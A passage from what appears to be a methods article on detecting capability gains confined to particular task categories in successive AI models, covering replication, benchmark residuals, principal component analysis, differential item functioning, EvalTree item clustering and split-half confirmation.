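A test that misses the 20-point gain can't support a claim that two real models are equal on long documents. Even when a test works, a finding of "no gain" in the control category needs a limit on how large a change could still be hidden. Kaplan reports this limit as the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. If the gain on short items has a 90% interval from −2 to 4 points, the evaluator can say that any gain there is probably below 4 points, but not that there was none.

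These controls check the measurement but not its interpretation. A null test compares a model with itself, so the training and the number of mistakes are the same on both sides. It therefore can't detect practice at the test task, or a scale or scoring rule that exaggerates a real improvement.

### Repeating the result on new items

The last check is to repeat the comparison on held-out items from the same category. This shows whether the gain extends to the rest of the category, and it removes the part of the gain that came from luck when the category was chosen for its high score.

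The BioMysteryBench interaction still needs such a test. Vals AI ran the revised benchmark three times on each of 30 models, but it used no new problems, reported only overall scores, and didn't include Opus 4.7 or Opus 4.8 in its ranking. A proper replication would test both models under the same conditions on new problems, written in the same way, that human experts had already tried to solve.

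Some private benchmarks already provide part of the evidence needed to identify a real confined gain. AutomationBench tests whether agents can carry out work in business software. On its held-out tasks, Anthropic reports scores of 15.5% for Opus 4.8 and 9.9% for Opus 4.7. Memorisation is unlikely to explain that gain, but without a control category, the result can't show that the gain is confined to this kind of work.

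A replication should be larger than the original test, because the true effect is probably smaller than the first estimate. If an 18-point interaction is really 12 points, the replication needs (18 ÷ 12)² = 2.25 times as many items to have the same power. The evaluator should fix the categories, settings, scoring rule and analysis before running the replication, and someone who doesn't know which items produced the first result should write the new ones.

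The size of a replication's estimate matters as well as its significance. Suppose the first test found an interaction of 18 points with a standard error of 6, and the replication finds 8 points with a standard error of 4. The difference of 10 points has a standard error of 7.2, so the two results are compatible. If the evaluator named the category before the first test, the best estimate is a weighted average of about 11 points, with more weight on the more precise result. If the evaluator chose the category because its gain stood out, the first estimate is probably too high, and the replication's 8 points is the safer figure.

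## Finding improvements in categories nobody thought to test

The designs described so far test for a suspected gain, using categories the evaluator fixes in advance. But a new model may have improved at something nobody suspects. Kelsey Piper's authorship test revealed one such gain in Opus 4.7 only because she had already been trying it on earlier models. To search systematically, an evaluator can look for results that are better than expected from the model's other results. These can be results on whole benchmarks, single items, or groups of items that software puts together.

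### Predicting scores from general ability

A generally better model should score higher on most benchmarks, so a rise in one score is surprising only if it exceeds what the general improvement predicts. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give each AI model one number for its ability. Each benchmark gets one number for its difficulty and another for its slope, which sets how fast scores rise with ability:

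**Log-odds of the expected score = slope × (ability − difficulty)**

A model whose ability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Above that point the expected score climbs along an S-shaped curve towards 100%.

Software adjusts the numbers until the predictions are as close as possible to the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. On this scale, GPT-4o has an ability of 1.77 and GPT-5 at high effort has 2.65.

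The residual is the actual score minus the expected one. In this invented example, ability rises from 2.4 in the old model to 2.6 in the new one, and every benchmark has a slope of 3.

| Benchmark (difficulty) | Old model, expected / actual | New model, expected / actual | Expected gain | Actual gain | Unexpected part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions (1.8) | 86 / 87 | 92 / 92 | +6 | +5 | −1 |
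| Spreadsheet repair (2.5) | 43 / 42 | 57 / 71 | +14 | +29 | +15 |
| Map reading (3.0) | 14 / 16 | 23 / 15 | +9 | −1 | −10 |

General improvement accounts for about half of the 29-point gain on spreadsheets, because scores near 50% move the most when ability rises. The map reading score hardly changed, although general improvement should have raised it by 9 points, so map reading is worth examining too.

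The prediction for each benchmark should use an ability estimated from the model's scores on the other benchmarks. Otherwise a high spreadsheet score raises the model's estimated ability, which shrinks the spreadsheet residual and makes the model's other scores look lower than expected. This matters most for models with few scores, and Ho and colleagues included models with as few as four.

On average, the predictions accounted for 81% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. Some of the errors formed a pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models beat their predictions and several Claude models fell short. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that developers specialise. Many of the scores came from outside sources that didn't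 use the same harness for every model, so a single gap between predicted and actual scores may instead reflect how the test was run.

Epoch AI's capability index, which put Opus 4.7 only one point above Opus 4.6, uses the same method. Epoch AI publishes a curve for each benchmark that gives the expected score at every index value, so an evaluator can look up a prediction without fitting anything. The method works only on whole benchmarks, so a gain on a tenth of a benchmark's items will produce a residual a tenth as large as the same gain on all of them.

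### Burnham's second dimension

Several small residuals may share a cause. In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham used principal component analysis to look for such patterns. This technique finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variation between models, then a second sum that captures the most of what remains.

The first sum captured about half the variation. Its main weights were all positive and fairly similar, from 0.19 to 0.30, so it works much like an average and measures general ability. The largest weights in the second sum were these:

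| Benchmark | What it involves | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work by an agent | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a game | +0.33 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | −0.26 |
| VPCT | Physics problems in pictures | −0.28 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |

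The five highest-scoring models on this second dimension were all Claude models and the five lowest were all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues describe it as being strong at coding but poor at vision and mathematics. Burnham named agent tasks as the strength instead of coding, and put a question mark after mathematics, where only one benchmark has a large weight.

The finding is tentative because the second dimension was barely larger than random data would produce. Burnham also filled in a model's missing scores using the five most similar models, so an unusual strength could not appear on a benchmark the model had not been tested on.

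### Is progress mostly general?

These results may mean that most progress is general and confined gains are exceptions. Burnham describes two worlds that would both produce such data. In the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs very different tasks, so a developer who raises it improves them all. In the "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because customers want all the abilities and developers fund work on each. He takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, where a gain could be confined to one ability whenever a developer put most of its effort into that ability.

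Alternatively, existing benchmarks may be too alike to show gains confined to some kinds of task. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models, scoring each pair of benchmarks on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The median was 0.73 overall, 0.79 for pairs in the same category, such as two mathematics benchmarks, and 0.68 for pairs in different categories, though one paragraph of the analysis swaps the last two figures. Ho and colleagues suspect that their own collection of benchmarks leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

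Both sets of figures are weak evidence about two consecutive releases, because the models span several years. A 2025 model will outscore one from 2019 on almost any benchmark, just as taller children know more words in a group aged 3 to 15. Among ten-year-olds, though, height is a poor guide to vocabulary. When the BenchHub team compared models with nearly equal overall scores, their scores in a single subject typically differed by almost four times as much as their overall scores. These were mostly not successive versions of one model, but the result suggests that progress can be general over years and still uneven from one release to the next.

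Burnham proposes testing a skill that is unusual for language models and checking whether models' scores follow their general ability. It's hard to know which skills are unusual, because developers don't disclose everything in the training data. Benchmarks on which top models do badly also attract more attention, which biases the choice of test. A search should include unusual tests as well as standard ones, since twenty similar benchmarks can't reveal a gain outside what they measure.

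### Claude Mythos Preview

Epoch AI used a variant of its index to check how far Claude Mythos Preview had advanced in hacking. The variant combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development. Epoch compared each model's score with the linear trend since early 2025 and expressed the difference in months. If the trend rises by 2 points a month, a model 14 points above it is seven months ahead.

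Epoch AI used this method to estimate the seven-month lead from the first section. Much of that lead came from big jumps on a few tests, such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (plausible range 1 to 5). Some testers had found Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 equal, partly because they used an early version of Mythos Preview rather than the stronger one that Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April.

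Epoch AI couldn't build a similar index for finding flaws because it knew of no benchmark for finding them in source code on which models still had room to improve. Its count of serious flaws at 21 organisations was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from the model itself.

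An evaluator can't subtract one result from the other to get an interaction, because one is a benchmark residual and the other is a count of real flaws. A direct test would be to give Mythos Preview and an older model the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each model finds and the working exploits it writes.

The seven-month lead is also relative to the trend in hacking, not to the model's own general ability. If Mythos Preview were seven months ahead on a general index too, its lead in hacking would be part of a general gain. The interaction is its lead in hacking minus its lead on the general index, both in months.

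### Comparing models of equal ability

Educational testers have long had a method for finding individual questions that show differential item functioning (DIF), meaning that people from two groups who have the same overall ability have different chances of answering correctly. *Checking Equity* (Martinková, Drabinová and colleagues, 2017) explains the method for biology teachers.

For language models, the groups could be an older and a newer generation. The evaluator sorts the models into bands by their scores on all the other items, then compares the generations within each band. Here are invented results for 50 models of each generation:

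| Score on the other items | Item A, older → newer | Item B, older → newer |
|---|---|---|
| Low (20 older models, 10 newer) | 30% → 50% | 30% → 30% |
| Middle (20 older, 20 newer) | 50% → 70% | 60% → 60% |
| High (10 older, 20 newer) | 70% → 85% | 90% → 90% |
| All models | 46% → 72% | 54% → 66% |

Newer models do better on both items overall. On item B, this is only because more of them are in the high-ability band, and newer and older models in the same band do equally well. On item A, newer models do better in every band, so general ability does not fully explain their advantage.

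The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no DIF. For item A it is about 2.4, but the p-value is 9%, so even 100 models aren't enough to establish DIF of this size on one item. An evaluator with hundreds of items also has to correct for testing all of them. A more promising approach is to read the items with the largest odds ratios and look for what they have in common.

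DIF is a sign that an item draws on a second skill, and doesn't mean that the item is faulty. On a Czech entrance test for medical school, women did better than equally able men on a question about childhood illnesses. Experts put this down to women spending more time with children, and kept the question because doctors need the knowledge. Someone searching for an unexpected gain in a language model wants to find this kind of second skill.

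The method requires old and new models of equal overall ability, but successive flagship models are rarely equal. Researchers can instead compare smaller new models with larger old ones, or new models at low effort with old ones at high effort. Twenty runs of one model don't count as twenty models, because they have the same strengths and gaps.

### What DIF has found in language models

In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) applied the method to HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that models should refuse. They compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models in three ability bands. They set the threshold for flagging an item by simulating 5,000 sets of results with no group differences. Thirteen of the 398 items exceeded the threshold.

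They then matched the models separately on direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario, and requests for copyrighted text. Only one item still exceeded the threshold. The overall score mixes different behaviours, since whether a model reproduces copyrighted text probably depends more on what it memorised than on its willingness to refuse. Two models with the same overall score can therefore differ on a whole kind of request.

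Stewart and colleagues warn that the narrower matching can also hide real differences between developers. Likewise, if a new model has improved only on requests inside scenarios, matching models on their scores for those requests hides the improvement. The evaluator should instead match on the total score or on items from other categories.

DIF can also distinguish a model's ability in a language from the effects of translating the questions. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models the same questions in several languages. They used the questions whose difficulty ranking varied least between languages as a common reference, then looked for others that became unexpectedly hard or easy in translation. Across 11 languages, the standard deviation of a mathematics question's rank averaged 48.5 places, but ranged from 3 to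 92 among the 250 questions. The instability came from particular questions rather than whole languages. An apparent gain in Swahili could therefore come from a few questions that changed in translation.

*Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning* (Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues, 2026) compared six chatbots with students on a chemistry test and a university entrance exam. It used a method based on logistic regression and found that the chatbots did unexpectedly well on chemistry questions with fixed rules, such as assigning oxidation states, and unexpectedly badly on some questions with diagrams, subtle wording or long calculations.

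The researchers also tried the Mantel-Haenszel method and rejected it as too noisy. In 50 placebo runs with random students in place of the chatbots, it flagged 34 of the 40 exam questions at least once. But it produced only 67 false flags in 2,000 tests, or 3.4%, which is within what an uncorrected 5% threshold allows. A bigger problem is that in the real comparison, the two methods disagreed about which group had the advantage on all 20 questions they both flagged. One method's labels were probably reversed, and the raw scores suggest it was Mantel-Haenszel. On one chemistry question, students scored 92% and chatbots 48%, yet the Mantel-Haenszel label indicated an advantage for chatbots.

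None of these studies compared an old generation of models with a new one, though Zeinfeld and colleagues plan to use DIF to track progress. Such a comparison would also be hard to interpret because, as *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) points out, newer models are both more capable and more likely to have seen the test items in training. The paper compares performance on each item's original wording with performance on a paraphrase that requires the same skill. A model that has the skill should do equally well on both, while one that memorised the item should do better on the original. Evaluators can use the same check on any group of items where newer models have an unexpected lead.

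### Letting software group the items

Results on single items are noisy, and reading hundreds of items to find what they have in common is slow. *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) automates grouping items in four stages.

1. A language model describes the skill that each item requires, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. Software converts each description into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar numbers.
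3. It divides the items into clusters with similar embeddings, then divides each cluster again, down to single items. The result is a tree with broad skills at the top and narrow ones below.
4. A language model names each group by summarising the groups inside it.

EvalTree then tests whether the model's accuracy in each group is significantly below a chosen threshold. It reports a group as a weakness only if accuracy is also significantly below the threshold in every sufficiently large subgroup. This rule stops EvalTree from reporting "algebra" when a model is bad at abstract algebra but good at arithmetic. On a set of competition mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini scored 75.1% on counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% on analysing geometric relationships with trigonometry.

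Groups identified as weak or strong mostly remained so on new items. Zeng and colleagues built each tree from a random part of a benchmark, then placed the remaining items in it by comparing embeddings, without looking at the scores. In four benchmarks, accuracy (or the win rate, for chats) on the new items was generally below the threshold in the weak groups and above it in the strong ones. The same was generally true when the new items came from a different benchmark, such as college mathematics instead of competition problems.

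The EvalTree paper also includes a positive control, which uses invented results for an imaginary model with ten known weaknesses. EvalTree usually identified these weaknesses more accurately than two earlier methods did. But it doesn't correct for testing many groups, so some of the weaknesses it reports on real data will be due to chance.

EvalTree identifies weaknesses in a single model, but an evaluator could adapt it to compare two. For each group of items, the software would count how often the new model wins when the two models' results differ. If the new model wins 80% of these items in one group, compared with 55% across the whole benchmark, its improvement may be specific to that kind of task.

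A model's result in a group may still stand out for reasons other than skill. In votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 ranked surprisingly low in a group that EvalTree labeled "inclusive and ethical communication". Many prompts in the group were toxic requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied over those that refused. Someone therefore has to read a group's items and the models' answers before trusting its name.

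Skill descriptions may also leave out the properties discussed in earlier sections. A question about a contract requires the same skill whether the contract has 2,000 tokens or 200,000, so both versions could end up in one group. The evaluator should also label items by input length, number of steps and number of constraints, and include those labels in the search.

### Search one half and confirm on the other

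All of these searches will turn up apparent gains even when there are no real ones, because the largest of many measured gains is partly luck. Suppose software has sorted 2,000 items into 40 groups of 50, and two equally good models disagree on a quarter of the items. If the evaluator searches half of the items, the largest of the 40 gains will be about 22 points on average.

An honest search therefore finds the category on one half of the items and confirms it on the other:

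1. Divide the items at random before looking at any results. Questions about the same document, near-duplicates and matched versions of one task must stay in the same half.
2. Search the first half with any method, as many times as necessary.
3. Write down a rule for which items belong to the category, and name a control category. Another person should be able to apply the rule without seeing the scores.
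4. Apply the rule to the second half and test the interaction once. If three categories go forward, correct for three tests, not for the 40 groups in the search.

If the second half doesn't confirm the gain, the evaluator can't adjust the category and retest it on that half, which would then be part of the search. The report should give the number of groups searched and the gain from the second half alone.

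Splitting the items makes real gains easier to miss. Suppose the new model truly gains 25 points in one group, because only the new model is right on 30% of the items and only the old model is right on 5%. With 25 of the group's items in the second half, even a simple test of the gain would be significant only about two times in three, and a test of the interaction less often. For a small benchmark, it is better to search all the items and write new ones to confirm the result.

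New items are also safer when the evaluator suspects a fault in the test. If the harness cuts off long documents or the answer key has the same kind of error throughout, both halves contain the fault and the false gain will pass. The natural way to confirm a gain found through benchmark residuals is to run a different benchmark of the same skill with another harness.
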